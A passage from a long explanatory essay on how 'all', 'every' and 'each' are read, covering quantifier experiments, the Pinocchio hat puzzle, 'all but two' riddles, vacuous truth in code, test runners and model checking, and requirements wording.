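Separate participants read only the preceding lines and estimated how likely the positive version was to hold for a random member of the group, for example, that a random vote counts. Higher estimates predicted "not all", but the effect was small. One step up on the statistical scale raised the predicted preference only from 0.64 to 0.65, so expectation left most of the variation unexplained. Words of denial such as "no" and "but" also made "not all" more likely. Intonation may matter as well, but readers of a transcript can't hear it. The task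 was also hard. Only 53% of the original participants passed both check questions, and the researchers excluded the rest.

These new results are about "every", but the same reasoning fits one of Neukom-Hermann's examples with "all". A writer notes that Sainsbury's now sells a magazine at the checkout, then wonders why "all supermarkets don't" do so. Readers have just learned that one supermarket does, so they can't take this to mean that none do.

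So people can disagree about whether "All the horses didn't jump" is true while agreeing about logic and about which horses jumped. Once they settle on one of the two formulas, they will agree on whether the sentence is true.

### Together or one by one

Suppose that ten boxes are waiting to go up in a lift, and a label on the pile reads "All the boxes weigh 100 kg". On the distributive reading, each box weighs 100 kg and the load is a tonne. On the collective reading, the ten boxes weigh 100 kg between them. The textbook formula gives only the distributive reading:

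∀x(Bx → Wx)

Here B stands for "is one of the boxes" and W for "weighs 100 kg". To express the collective reading, a logician needs a name for the whole pile, say p, and can then write Wp, which assigns the weight to the pile rather than to any box in it. The two readings coincide only if there is just one box.

"Each" removes the doubt, because "Each of the boxes weighs 100 kg" can only be distributive. For the same reason, "All of the soldiers surrounded the fortress" is fine but "Each of the soldiers surrounded the fortress" is odd, since one soldier can't surround a fortress. "Every" usually behaves like "each". If every girl built a raft, there were as many raft-buildings as girls, but if all the girls built a raft, they may have built one together. But "all" doesn't allow every kind of group property. "The boxes are numerous" is fine, but nobody says "All the boxes are numerous".

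"Each" and "every" also differ. Someone told to "determine whether each dragon is dangerous" might answer with a list, with yes for one dragon and no for another. If the instruction uses "every dragon" instead, a single yes or no seems to be enough.

In 2021 Knowlton and colleagues tested whether people also think differently when they hear these words in sentences with the same truth conditions. They compared two ways of understanding "Every big dot is blue". A person might think of the dots individually, each thing that is a big dot being blue, or think of the big dots as a group that is included in the blue things. These correspond roughly to the two notations for "all", ∀x(Ax → Bx) and A ⊆ B, which logicians treat as equivalent.

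Earlier research had shown that people who attend to a group can estimate its size fairly well without counting. So the researchers showed students a screen of 24 to 48 dots in several colours and sizes, and asked them to judge a sentence as true or false. After the dots disappeared, the students estimated how many there had been of a certain kind, such as the big ones. Each of the four experiments compared two wordings, with 24 students in the analysis.

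| Wordings compared | Better estimates of the group's size after |
| --- | --- |
| "each big dot" and "all big dots" | "all" |
| "each big dot" and "every big dot" | "every" |
| "each of the big dots" and "all of the big dots" | unclear, perhaps "all" |
| "every big dot" and "all of the big dots" | "all of the" |

The students judged about 96% of the sentences correctly whichever word they read, so they weren't confused about what would make the sentences true. The comparison between "each" and "every" is the most informative, because those sentences were both singular and differed only in that word. Knowlton and colleagues conclude that "each" leads people to think of individuals, while "every" and "all" lead them to think of a group. The last row suggests that a plural noun phrase adds to the effect.

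This difference is separate from the one between distributive and collective readings. A dot is blue regardless of the other dots, so all the sentences in the experiment were distributive, and "every", which rarely allows a collective reading, still grouped with "all". Speakers and logicians agree here about which proposition the speaker expressed and whether it is true. The difference lies in how people mentally represent that proposition.

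Word frequency might explain the result instead. "Each" is probably less common than "every" and "all", and students who spent more effort on the word may have had less attention left for the dots. Knowlton and colleagues describe a test that would ask about the properties of single dots instead of the size of the group. If "each" directs attention to individuals, people should do better on this test after "each", which the word's rarity couldn't explain.

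## The liar who says "All my hats are green"

In 2022 a Brazilian mathematics olympiad for public schools, the OBMEP, included a puzzle that depends on whether "all" can be true of nothing. Pinocchio always lies, and he says "All my hats are green." Pupils had to choose what follows:

- A: he has at least one hat.
- B: he has only one green hat.
- C: he has no hats.
- D: he has at least one green hat.
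- E: he has no green hats.

The puzzle was question 6 on the exam, according to *Utilizando questões da OBMEP para o ensino de lógica formal* (Kasper, 2025), a plan for teaching logic with olympiad questions. Since 2007 the exam has included at least one question that needs no school mathematics, and Kasper recalls that pupils usually discussed these questions the most afterwards. An English version of the puzzle had gone viral by late June, according to the Usenet post *Pinocchio always lies* (2022). One person replied to the post that he didn't see why the puzzle was difficult.

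Sally Rooney then used the puzzle in her novel *Intermezzo* (2024), in which Ivan, one of its two central brothers, discusses vacuous truth with Sylvia, an academic. The Irish Times' *Lessons in philosophy from Sally Rooney's latest novel* quotes Ivan's thought that "the difference between truth and lying is complicated". Alex Bellos took the puzzle from the novel for his *Guardian* column of 9 December 2024. Hakan Kjellerstrand's *Sally Rooney Hat Puzzle in Picat*, a program that solves the puzzle, reproduces the column's text. In the column's version, an unnamed liar replaces Pinocchio, and the question is whether we can conclude that he has some hats. Bellos also gave the five options and asked which, "if any", we can conclude.

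### The official answer

The official answer is A. With H for "is one of Pinocchio's hats" and G for "is green", the argument goes like this:

1. Pinocchio always lies, so his sentence is false.
2. On the textbook reading, his sentence is ∀x(Hx → Gx).
3. Its negation, ¬∀x(Hx → Gx), is therefore true, and this is equivalent to ∃x(Hx ∧ ¬Gx).
4. So Pinocchio has a hat that isn't green, and therefore at least one hat.

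Two examples rule out the other options. If Pinocchio owns just one hat, and it is red, his sentence is false, as a liar's sentence should be, but so are B, C and D. If he owns a red hat and a green one, his sentence and E are both false.

Bellos reaches A differently. Once he has ruled out B, D and E, he supposes that the liar has no hats. The sentence would then be vacuously true, but the liar never tells the truth. Bellos compares this with someone who has an empty shelf and says he has read all the books on it. He calls such statements true but meaningless, and says they convey nothing. That can't be quite right, because "All my hats are green" rules out owning a red hat, even when the speaker has no hats. If it ruled out nothing, it could never be false, and the liar could not say it.

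Kjellerstrand's program checks the answer by going through every case for a fixed stock of hats. Each hat either belongs to the liar or doesn't, and is either green or not, so n hats allow 4ⁿ arrangements. The sentence is true if no hat is both his and some other colour. That leaves three possibilities for each hat, or 3ⁿ arrangements, so the number in which the sentence is false is

4ⁿ − 3ⁿ

With two hats this gives 16 − 9 = 7 arrangements, and with ten it gives 989,527. Option A is the only one that is true in all of them. But the program doesn't show whether "All my hats are green" is true when the speaker has no hats, because Kjellerstrand had to decide that when he wrote it. He counts the sentence as true when the number of the liar's hats equals the number of his green hats. If the liar has no hats, both numbers are zero, so the sentence counts as true.

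### Where the other answers come from

*BosGuy brain teaser* (BosGuy, 2022) put the puzzle to a blog's readers and received six comments. Two readers chose E, another decided that Pinocchio had no hats, and nobody chose A outright. Six comments are too few to show how people generally answer, but it is easy to see how people reach these answers.

Someone who chooses E has treated "None of my hats are green" as the opposite of "All my hats are green". But these are contraries, so both can be false, and from the lie we can infer only the contradictory, "Not all my hats are green". Kasper, a teacher, expects many pupils to make this mistake but hadn't tried the lesson on a class. Kasper suggests asking pupils how they would show that "All ducks have white plumage" is false. One duck of another colour is enough.

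D is tempting because "not all" usually suggests "some". Kasper seems to make this mistake on a similar exam question, which asks what follows if "All the students study" is false. He infers first that some students study, and then that some don't. The second conclusion is the right answer if "all" has its textbook meaning, but the first doesn't follow, because it may be that none of them study.

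The reader who thought Pinocchio had no hats explained that you can't believe anything he says. On this view, Pinocchio also wants us to believe that he has hats, so that must be false too. But on the one-or-more reading, his statement has two parts that can't both be false: he has a hat, and none of his hats is a colour other than green. If he has no hats, the second part is true. So if the statement is false, exactly one part is false, and we can't tell from the puzzle which one.

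### The answer under each reading

The table shows whether "All my hats are green" is true for five possible collections. Pinocchio can say it only when it is false, so A follows only if he has a hat in every case where the sentence is false.

| Pinocchio owns | Zero-or-more | One-or-more | Presuppositional | Two-or-more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hats | true | false | neither | false |
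| One green hat | true | true | true | false |
| One red hat | false | false | false | false |
| One green hat and one red | false | false | false | false |
| Two green hats | true | true | true | true |

On the zero-or-more reading, the sentence is false only if he has a hat that isn't green, so A follows. A also follows on accounts that keep these truth conditions and explain why the sentence sounds odd by an implicature, a separate presupposition or the way people check it. A hatless Pinocchio would suggest something false but say something true, and the puzzle doesn't allow him to say anything true.

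On the one-or-more (Aristotelian) reading, a hatless Pinocchio says something false and so could be the liar in the puzzle. A therefore doesn't follow. Nor does C, because he might own a red hat. We can conclude only that if he has any hats, at least one isn't green. In Kjellerstrand's terms, if there are n hats in the stock, this reading also makes the sentence false in the 2ⁿ arrangements where the liar owns none of them. With two hats, that raises the number of arrangements in which the sentence is false from 7 to 11.

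If "all" presupposes that there are hats, a hatless speaker's sentence is neither true nor false. Whether A follows then depends on what a liar is. Bellos defines a liar as someone who makes only false statements. Such a liar can't say the sentence unless he owns a hat, so A follows. But if "always lies" means only that Pinocchio never says anything true, he can say it without owning a hat, and A doesn't follow. So Strawson, who rejected the textbook reading, could still accept the official answer if the setter used Bellos's definition.

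On the two-or-more reading, none of the options follows, because the sentence is false both for someone with no hats and for someone whose only hat is green. But the truth conditions of "all" probably don't include a minimum of two, as the broken pencils suggested. If speakers only presuppose that there are several hats, a liar who makes only false statements must have at least two, and A follows again.

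On the textbook reading, a liar who says "All my hats are green" must have a hat, but an honest person who says it may have none. This may be part of why the official answer feels wrong to people. They are used to learning things from honest speakers, but here they learn more from the liar about whether the speaker owns a hat. On the one-or-more reading, only the honest speaker must have a hat. On the presuppositional account, with Bellos's definition of a liar, both must.

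A pupil in the exam could have reached A without accepting the textbook reading, because A is the only one of the five options that any of these readings supports. Someone who thinks that "all" requires at least one hat, but trusts the setters to have included a right answer, can work out that they must have meant something else. This is a conversational inference, like the one about "only one" in the puzzle about two children. The version in the novel doesn't allow this inference, since "no" is a possible answer to whether we can conclude that the liar has some hats. Bellos's "if any" also prevents it.

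### Whether a hatless speaker has lied

Suppose a club admits only people who own a hat. An applicant who owns none tells the secretary "All my hats are green", and he lets her in. She has deceived him, but it is less clear that she has lied.

On the traditional definition, a person lies if she says something she believes is false, intending to deceive. Someone who misleads may have the same intention, but she says something she believes is true and relies on the listener to draw a false conclusion. If "all" has its textbook truth conditions and the applicant knows this, she has misled the secretary without lying, like the woman who answered "I have to work" when asked about the party.

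On the Aristotelian account, what the applicant said is false, and if she knew that, she lied. A logician who said the same thing, believing it to be true, would also have said something false. But she would not have lied by the traditional definition, even if she meant to deceive, because that definition requires the speaker to believe that what she says is false.

The presuppositional account is harder to apply because it treats the applicant's statement as neither true nor false. If she understood this, she didn't believe the statement was false. Someone who thinks she lied could widen the definition of a lie to include any deceptive statement that the speaker doesn't believe to be true. But then a student who bluffs in an oral exam, confidently stating a date he has no opinion about, would also be lying. Many people would call that dishonest but not a lie.

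Courts have had to make a similar distinction. In 1973 the US Supreme Court overturned the perjury conviction of Samuel Bronston, a film producer. A lawyer had asked him under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal account. The court held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads, and that the lawyer should have asked a further question. By that standard, the secretary should have asked the applicant whether she owned any hats.

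This defence works only if her sentence is literally true, and most people would be hard to persuade of that. In the surveys about American kings, hardly anyone judged "every" sentences about things that don't exist to be true. But the respondents were judging sentences, and people can find a sentence false or odd without thinking that the speaker lied. Strawson's seller, who invented a lodger with a better offer, is perhaps a closer comparison. "I never said I had any hats" sounds almost as lame as the seller's defence that the question of truth doesn't arise.

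The everyday sense of "lie" also complicates the puzzle, because a liar in this sense can be wrong about the facts. Suppose Pinocchio has no hats but believes he still owns a red one. If he says "All my hats are green" to deceive us, he has lied, although his sentence is true on the textbook reading. We could conclude only that he believes he has a hat that isn't green. And if misleading someone counts as lying, a Pinocchio who knows he has no hats could say the sentence however we read it.

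### What the puzzle has to stipulate

For A to be the right answer whatever the reader thinks about English, the setter has to make two things clear:

- Everything Pinocchio says is false, whatever he believes, and not just misleading or without a truth value.
- "All my hats are green" is true if he has no hats.

Bellos stated the first by defining a liar. For the second, he told readers that the question came from a maths exam and that the answer relies on some basic assumptions about formal logic. Readers who have studied logic will know which assumption matters, but others find out only when they read the solution.

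The word "my" may also require the speaker to have a hat. A reader who thinks it does could accept the textbook meaning of "all" and still reject A. "Every hat I own is green" would avoid this problem, but readers could still disagree about whether "every" requires the speaker to own a hat.

A setter could avoid both by having Pinocchio say "I don't own a hat that isn't green". Nearly everyone would agree that this is true of someone with no hats, so if it is false, he must own a hat. The puzzle would have the same answer but would hardly be difficult, because the difficulty comes mostly from the word "all".

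Another way is to state that there are hats. IMPA's *Soluções dos exercícios 19 a 24* (2024), from the institute that runs the olympiad, solves a variant in which Pinocchio tries on one of his hats and says "I have a hat that isn't green." This is false, so all his hats are green. Because he has a hat, this conclusion follows on both the zero-or-more and one-or-more readings. Without that detail, he might have had no hats, and the conclusion would have followed only on the zero-or-more reading.

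The original puzzle can't use this solution, because telling readers that Pinocchio has a hat would give away the answer. But a puzzle setter could say that he owns several hats and ask what his lie shows about their colour. The answer, on every reading in the table, is that at least one of them isn't green.

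## "All except two of my pets are dogs": one riddle, three readings

Like the Pinocchio puzzle, another riddle depends on whether "all" can be true of nothing, but it also depends on whether "dogs" can mean a single dog. *Pavel Likes Pets* (Khovanova, 2025) describes a version that Khovanova set in the entrance test for STEP, a mathematics programme for school students. All of Pavel's pets except two are dogs, all except two are cats, and all except two are parrots. The rest are cockroaches. How many of each kind does he have?

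Let T be the total number of pets and r the number of cockroaches. If all except two are dogs, there are T − 2 dogs, and by the same reasoning T − 2 cats and T − 2 parrots. No animal belongs to two kinds, so the four numbers add up to the total:

3(T − 2) + r = T

This simplifies to r = 6 − 2T. Since r can't be negative, T is at most 3. The number of dogs can't be negative either, so T is at least 2. That leaves two answers:

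- T = 3 and r = 0: one dog, one cat, one parrot and no cockroaches.
- T = 2 and r = 2: two cockroaches and nothing else.

A reader of Khovanova's blog gave the general solution as x dogs, x cats, x parrots and 2 − 2x cockroaches. With whole animals, x has to be 0 or 1. Another reader suggested that Pavel was a poor taxidermist who owned half a dog, half a cat, half a parrot and one cockroach.

### How many answers each reading gives

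The algebra allows zero dogs, but whether English does depends on how one reads "All his pets except two are dogs". The same is true of the statements about cats and parrots.

| Reading | Fewest dogs allowed | Pets that fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-or-more | 0 | one dog, one cat and one parrot; or two cockroaches |
| One-or-more | 1 | one dog, one cat and one parrot |
| Two-or-more | 2 | none |

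The last row follows from the general solution. If Pavel had two dogs, two cats and two parrots, he would need minus two cockroaches.

Most people who hear the riddle expect the answer "three". To reach it, they have to let "dogs" cover one dog and so give up the multiplicity inference, the usual step from a plural noun to "more than one". But if they think three is the only answer, they have kept "at least one". The expected answer already departs from what the sentence would normally suggest, since someone with one dog, one cat and one parrot would hardly ever say that all her pets except two are dogs.

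If Pavel has three pets, Khovanova's last sentence, "The rest of the pets are cockroaches," applies to nothing, because no pets are left over. A solver who required every group in the riddle to have at least one member would therefore have to reject this answer as well as the two-pet answer, which has no dogs, cats or parrots.

### What "except two" takes away

Linguists call phrases like "except two" and "but John" exceptives. The obvious account of them is subtraction: take the exceptions out of the group, then apply "all" to whatever remains. If A is the set of Pavel's pets, B the set of dogs and C the set of exceptions, this gives

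A − C ⊆ B

Subtracting two pets doesn't fully capture "except two", because the two pets must also not be dogs. Suppose that Pavel has one dog and one cat. If we subtract both, no pets are left, so "All his pets except two are dogs" would be true on the zero-or-more reading. The sentences about cats and parrots would be true for the same reason. But one of the two pets we subtracted is a dog, so it isn't an exception to "all his pets are dogs".

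Von Fintel (2000), in *Exceptive Constructions (1)*, sets out the repair that he first published in 1993. The exceptions must be the smallest set whose removal makes the "all" statement true, and any other set that does the job must include them:

for every set S, if A − S ⊆ B, then C ⊆ S

Removing S makes the statement true only if S contains every pet that isn't a dog. The smallest such set is the set of non-dogs among the pets, so the two conditions together amount to

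A − B = C

The exceptions are exactly the pets that are not dogs. When the speaker gives a number instead of naming the exceptions, some set of that size must fit this condition. For "all but two", this gives |A − B| = 2, the definition in *Some formal analyses of determiners* (Potts, 2022), which presents it as a possible definition that may not be right for English. It also justifies the first step of the algebra, that there are T − 2 dogs.

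The formula also requires the exceptions to be pets, because A − B contains nothing outside A. Without this requirement, Pavel could have no pets. In *Simple riddle and Boolean logic*, a contributor answered zero to a version about cars, then withdrew the answer after noticing the words "but 2 of". One of Khovanova's students avoided the requirement by giving Pavel a single pet, a cockroach named Two. Since Pavel has no other pets, all his pets except Two are dogs, and also cats and parrots.

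Linguists disagree about why listeners infer that the exceptions belong to the group. Hoeksema (1987), in *The Logic of Exception*, treats the inference as an implicature: a speaker who says "all students but Jim" would have no reason to mention Jim if he weren't a student. Edward Keenan and Jonathan Stavi had made it part of the truth conditions. Hoeksema objected that the inference survives in questions. If someone asks whether every student but Jim passed, "No, Jim is not a student" is a very odd reply. Von Fintel's handout includes Barbara Partee's answer, a longer reply: "No, every student passed. Jim isn't a student." That sounds much better, which suggests that the first reply was odd mainly because it left out whether the students had passed.

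Trinh's more recent *Exceptives and cardinality* derives the requirement by comparing sentences. A listener who hears "All students except John and Mary came" gathers that John and Mary are students, that neither came, and that all the other students did. Subtraction provides only the last of these. Trinh's theory adds that the sentences with fewer exceptions, such as "All students except John came", must be false. If Mary weren't a student, or if she had come, the shorter sentence would be true too. So she must be a student who didn't come.

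None of this requires any pets to remain after the subtraction. If Pavel's only pets are two cockroaches, he has two pets that aren't dogs, so |A − B| = 2 as required. Shalom Lappin's rival account, which von Fintel's handout also covers, requires the group to be nonempty only before the subtraction, and Pavel's two cockroaches meet that condition.

The presuppositional account of "all" could still rule out the two cockroaches, depending on which group counts as the restrictor. Trinh attaches the exceptive to the noun, so that "all" applies to "pets except those two". If the only pets are two cockroaches, that restrictor is empty and the presupposition fails. Hoeksema thinks "all but three" in "all but three of the students" is best analysed as a single complex quantifier. The restrictor is then "the students", or "my pets" in the riddle, which is not empty, so the presupposition is satisfied.

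Trinh argues that the exceptive attaches to the noun. The evidence is that "All four members of The Beatles except John Lennon gave an interview" sounds odd, even with "three" in place of "four". That evidence concerns named exceptions, so it may not carry over to "all but two". Khovanova wrote "All his pets except two", while other versions have "All but two of my cars". The position of "two" is unlikely to change the number of right answers.

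### What students and ChatGPT found

Nearly a hundred students took Khovanova's test. Most of them found the three-pet answer, but many missed the one with two cockroaches. Khovanova gave ChatGPT the whole test in 2025, and its only mistake was missing the cockroach answer; it did find the three-pet one.

These results don't show that the students took "all" to require at least one, because a student who finds one dog, one cat and one parrot has an answer that works and may not look for another. Conversely, in a forum thread about the car version, a contributor who worked out both answers recalled meeting the pet version at primary school, thinking of two and never considering three. To find out how the students read "all", Khovanova could have shown them the two cockroaches and asked whether they fitted the riddle.

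Khovanova knew that the riddle had a second solution. Her earlier post *Recounting Cats* quotes a version from a collection of children's puzzles, in which all but two of Wendy's cats are Siamese, all but two are Persian, and all but two are Maine Coon. She told readers that the puzzle had "the expected answer and an unexpected answer". The unexpected answer is that Wendy has two cats of some other breed.

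Wendy's puzzle doesn't mention any other breed, though, so solvers can also miss the second answer by assuming there are none. In the thread about cars, someone added up the Fords, Toyotas and Hondas, wrote 3(x − 2) = x and got x = 3. That equation is correct only if there are no other makes, in which case three is the only answer even on the zero-or-more reading. The solver may therefore have missed the second answer without objecting to having no Fords. Khovanova's cockroaches make the possibility of other pets harder to overlook.

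### Arguments about cars and cows

Roxberry opened the thread *Logical Riddle* by asking a physics forum to settle an argument. In the riddle, all but two of roxberry's cars are Fords, all but two are Toyotas, and all but two are Hondas. Roxberry thought the answer was obviously three cars. Roxberry had no objection to "There are zero Fords in my garage", but argued that anyone who says "all but two" of their cars are Fords must have more than two cars. An opponent with a technical background had called the sentence "potentially misleading, but true" when the speaker has two cars and neither is a Ford.

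Another contributor defended the opponent's reading by pointing to its use in proofs. Suppose a mathematician shows that everything in a group S, except the members of a smaller group T, has a certain property, and then shows that nothing can have that property. It follows that S contains nothing beyond T. A detective might reason in the same way that everyone in the house last night, except the cook and the butler, must have left by the back gate. The gate was locked and nobody used it, so only the cook and the butler were there. If the first statement required somebody else to have been in the house, the detective would have contradicted himself. This shows that a speaker who doesn't yet know who was there can use "all except" even if there was nobody besides the exceptions. Roxberry presumably knows what is in the garage, so the detective's statement is closer to the notice about trespassers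 than to a report about cars.

Users of a different message board argued over a homework question about farm animals. As *Second Grade Math Riddles* records, a Mr Carter says of his animals that "All are cows except two", and he says the same of horses and sheep. The children had to say whether they could work out how many animals he had. The teacher's answer was no, which is right on the zero-or-more reading, because there could be two or three. On the one-or-more reading, the answer would be yes.

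One contributor could not see how "all" could ever mean "none". The best reply was that it doesn't have to, because "all except two" means two fewer than all. If there are two animals, "all" means two, and two fewer than two is zero. This answers the objection as stated, but not the harder question of whether people use "all except two" when nothing is left.

A better argument against the answer of two animals used an example. If someone tells you that all the students are in the hall except two, you would be surprised to open the door and find nobody there. But you would also be surprised to find only one student. Someone who replied to the example agreed about the surprise, and explained that the sentence implies at least two students are in the hall. On that reading, the riddle about cows has no answer, so surprise can't explain why two animals is wrong and three is right.

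Another contributor complained that exceptions are "by definition the 'odd ones out'" and so can never be half the group or more. The objection has some merit. Peters and Westerståhl (2023), in *The semantics of exceptives*, hold that an exceptive limits a generalization, and that exceptions falsify a generalization if they are common enough. If Pavel's only pets are two cockroaches, they are hardly exceptions. But the three-pet answer has the same problem, since two of the three pets are exceptions to "Pavel's pets are dogs". If exceptions had to be a minority, Pavel would need at least five pets. For five pets, the equation gives minus four cockroaches, which is impossible.

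### Whether a setter can insist on three

Defenders of "three" have a better argument than any of these. The evidence on plurals suggests that "dogs" can literally apply to one dog, whereas hardly anyone in the surveys about American kings accepted an "every" sentence about things that don't exist. So it isn't arbitrary to give up "more than one" while keeping "at least one". The question "How many cars do I have?" also suggests that there is a single answer, and only the one-or-more reading gives exactly one, so a solver who trusts the setter has a reason to choose it.

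That makes three a sensible first answer to the car version, but it doesn't show that two is wrong. The surveys tested restrictors with no members, whereas "my cars" has two members if the speaker owns two Kias. Linguists haven't settled how the parts of "all but two" combine, so it's unclear whether an empty remainder should count in the same way. The suggestion of a single answer is also weak evidence in a riddle, since the setter may want solvers to find an answer they didn't expect.

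Khovanova was right to count both answers to her version, and a setter who accepted only three would be wrong. Someone who rejects the two cockroaches because they leave no dogs should also reject the three pets because they leave no cockroaches. The three pets could be allowed if "the rest" just means "any others", which speakers can say even if there are none. But a solver who reads "the rest" that generously has little reason to object when another solver reads "all except two" the same way. The riddle was also part of a mathematics test, where the zero-or-more reading is standard.

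A reader sent the riddle to the website AskPhilosophers with the answer "2 or 3" and wondered whether people add the assumption that "all" means at least one. A setter who wants solvers to assume this can say in the riddle that Pavel has at least one dog. The answer is then three, whether or not "all" implies at least one, provided that one dog counts as "dogs".

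## Stating goals and instructions so that "all" has one meaning

A program that acts on an "all" statement has to use one reading of "all". The designers of Python and JavaScript chose the logicians' reading, on which an "all" statement about an empty group is true. Engineers who rely on such statements have since found several ways to detect when one is true only because the group is empty.

### Empty lists in code

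Python's all() function checks whether every item in a list is true. Real Python's *all()* shows that the function returns False for a list with one false item and True for an empty list. The function goes through the items in order and returns False at the first false one. If it reaches the end without finding one, it returns True, and with an empty list it reaches the end immediately.

JavaScript's every() behaves the same way, returning true for an empty list even if no possible item could pass the test. A copy of its documentation at the University of New Brunswick compares it to "for all" in mathematics. In Go Make Things' *The Array.prototype.every() method always returns true for an empty array*, Axel Rauschmayer defends this behaviour by arguing that people intuitively count "All humans that live on Venus have blue skin" as true, because nobody lives there. The surveys about American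 kings suggest that most people don't, so the mathematical comparison is the better defence.

Programmers can also be wrong about which items count. JavaScript lists can have gaps, and every() skips them. In an example from MDN, a widely used reference for web programmers, a list of length three has a 2 at each end and a gap in the middle, and every() returns true when used to test whether all its items equal 2.

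In *any(), all() and empty iterable*, a discussion on a Python mailing list, John O'Hagan (2009) said his code had produced false positives because he hadn't expected all() to return true for an empty iterable. Zarrabeitia Gomez (2009) explained that all() and its partner any() correspond to the logicians' ∀ and ∃. Someone else pointed out that "all the items are true" means the same as "no items are false". O'Hagan replied that all the items are then also false, or blue. He was right on the textbook reading, and his complaint was fair, because a programmer who doesn't know whether the list was empty learns little from the answer.

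A contributor who signed as tkc wrote a version of all() that looks for a first item before it checks anything. If there is none, the program stops with an error called "UnderdefinedBecauseNoElementsToCompareToTrue". This version implements Strawson's account, since an empty list gives neither True nor False. But tkc thought it would be easier to change the documentation than the function. Raymond Hettinger (2009), who had written the documentation, replied that its first sentence was only a lead-in to sample code that covered the empty case. That sentence now includes the words "or if the iterable is empty" in the Python 3 documentation, as quoted in Python Cheatsheet's *Python all() built-in function*.

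A programmer who wants the one-or-more reading can write

len(checks) > 0 and all(checks)

Whether "all" is true of an empty list matters when a decision depends on the result. Suppose a script publishes a new version of a program if all(checks) is true. If the file that lists the checks fails to load and leaves the list empty, the script will publish an unchecked version.

Test runners, the programs that find and run a project's tests, commonly guard against this. According to pytest's *Exit codes*, this Python test runner finishes with code 0 if all the tests passed, 1 if some failed and 5 if it found no tests. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means a problem, so an automatic build will normally stop at a 5. The programmer can also see from the separate code that no test has failed.

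Jest, a test runner for JavaScript, also reports a failure by default when it finds no tests. The option --passWithNoTests, which Debian's manual page *JEST.JS(1)* describes as "Will not fail if no tests are found", changes this. That can be the right choice when Jest is set to run only the tests related to changed files, since someone who has edited only a help page would expect it to find none. But someone who has mistyped the name of the test folder would also get none, and would want to know that no tests had run.

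### Requests that never come

Engineers who design chips and control systems often use model checking, in which a program examines every state that a model of the system can reach and tests whether a specification always holds. A typical specification is "every request is eventually followed by a grant":

AG(req → AF grant)

"A" means "on every possible course of events", "G" means "at every moment", and "F" means "at that moment or some later one". The formula therefore requires that whenever a request occurs, a grant occurs then or later, however events continue.

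A system that never receives a request satisfies this formula. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi use this example in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, where they describe a growing awareness that engineers should suspect an error even when model checking succeeds. The error may be in the model. If the designer misspells the name of the request signal, for instance, no request can occur in the model and the specification passes. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, call such passes a serious problem in practice because they mislead people into thinking a system is correct.

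Beer and colleagues developed a method for detecting these passes automatically. They count a pass as vacuous if some part of the specification makes no difference to the result, so the method changes one part and checks again. For "AF grant", the most demanding replacement is a statement that is never true:

1. The model checker finds that AG(req → AF grant) holds.
2. It then checks AG(req → false), which is equivalent to AG ¬req, "no request ever occurs".
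3. If this holds too, the original specification passed only because there were no requests.
4. If it doesn't hold, the model checker produces a counterexample, which is a run of the system with a request in it. Because the original specification passed, a grant must follow if that run continues. The engineer now has an example of the specification at work.

The same method can test whether the requests matter. Replacing "req" with a statement that is always true gives AG AF grant, which means "there will always be another grant". A lift that stops at every floor all day, whether or not anyone presses a button, passes this check. It therefore passed the original check vacuously in Beer's sense, even though there may have been plenty of requests.

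A vacuous pass can reflect a good design or a mistake in the model. "Every case of overheating is followed by a shutdown" passes vacuously if the design makes overheating impossible, which is better than a shutdown. It also passes vacuously if the engineer forgot to include the heater in the model. Vacuity detection flags both cases without distinguishing them, so the engineer knows to investigate.

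Even when requests do occur, the formula doesn't require a separate grant for each one, though it may sound as if it does. Three requests followed by a single grant satisfy it, because that grant comes after each of them. An engineer who wants separate grants has to say so, for example by numbering the requests.

### "All" and "each" in written requirements

*From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) cites a survey in which 71.8% of the documents available for working out what software should do were in everyday language, and only 5.3% were in a formal language. The handbook is for people who write software requirements or contracts, and much of its advice on "all" concerns whether a statement applies to each member of a group or to the group as a whole.

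| Sentence | Possible meanings | Clearer wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All persons have a unique national insurance number | one number each, or one for everybody | Each person has a unique national insurance number |
| All lights in the room are connected to a single switch | one shared switch, or a switch for each light | All lights in the room share a single switch |
| Students enroll in six courses per term | six courses each, or six between them | Each student enrolls in six courses per term |
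| Both cost $1.50 | $1.50 each, or $1.50 together | Each costs $1.50 |

In the last example, one of the handbook's authors was sending two envelopes at a post office. The clerk told him "Both cost $1.50", meaning $1.50 each, or $3.00 in total. He thought $1.50 was the total, so he handed over $2.00 and waited for his change.

Nobody misunderstands the sentence about national insurance, because people know how the numbers work. To show what happens without that knowledge, the handbook replaces the term with a nonsense word. "All persons have a unique qwertyuiop" could have either meaning. A programmer new to a business often lacks the same kind of knowledge. Berry and Kamsties (2005), in *The syntactically dangerous all and plural in specifications*, report that writers in different languages face similar grammatical problems, so the problem isn't peculiar to English.

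Their rule is to use "each" with a singular noun for a property of every member, and to keep "all" for properties of the whole group. This is stricter than ordinary English and helps only if the reader knows the rule. Berry and colleagues similarly argue that two people understand each other if both know the rules of grammar or neither does, but that someone who knows them may misunderstand someone who doesn't. They think the sentence about lights officially describes a shared switch, but that most people would read it as a switch for each light. That seems doubtful, since plenty of rooms have one switch for several lights. But a writer who can't predict how readers will take a sentence should change it anyway.

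Replacing "all" with "each" doesn't settle whether a sentence is true when the group is empty. The handbook translates "All dogs are white" and "Each dog is white" into the same formula with ∀, and both are true if there are no dogs. The handbook also suggests several replacements for a hotel sign that read "Any electrical appliance is not allowed in the pool area". One of them, "All electrical appliances are not allowed in the pool area", has the same ambiguity as the sentence about the horses that didn't jump, because it could mean that only some appliances are forbidden. Another, "No electrical appliance is allowed", has just one meaning.

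Chris Rupp and Rolf Goetz observed that many requirements with words like "all", "never" and "always" are untrue, according to a University of Waterloo page about Berry's research. The risky ones describe how the world is, such as "All customers have an email address", rather than what the system should do, such as "The system shall send all customers a receipt". A single customer without an email address makes the first sentence false, and a program that relies on it may then fail to carry out the second.

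Asking about such cases early is cheapest. By the handbook's estimate, an error costs ten times as much to fix during programming as in the requirements, and about 200 times as much once the software is in use.

### How language models read "all" and "some"

People increasingly give instructions to AI language models in ordinary prose, without knowing which reading of "all" the model will use. The word is safest when the group has a known size and at least one member. *Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small open models on descriptions of mixed groups, such as five patients who took a drug, only three of whom got better. The models judged "All the patients improved" false and "Not all the patients improved" true, with at least 96% of answers correct on each type of sentence.

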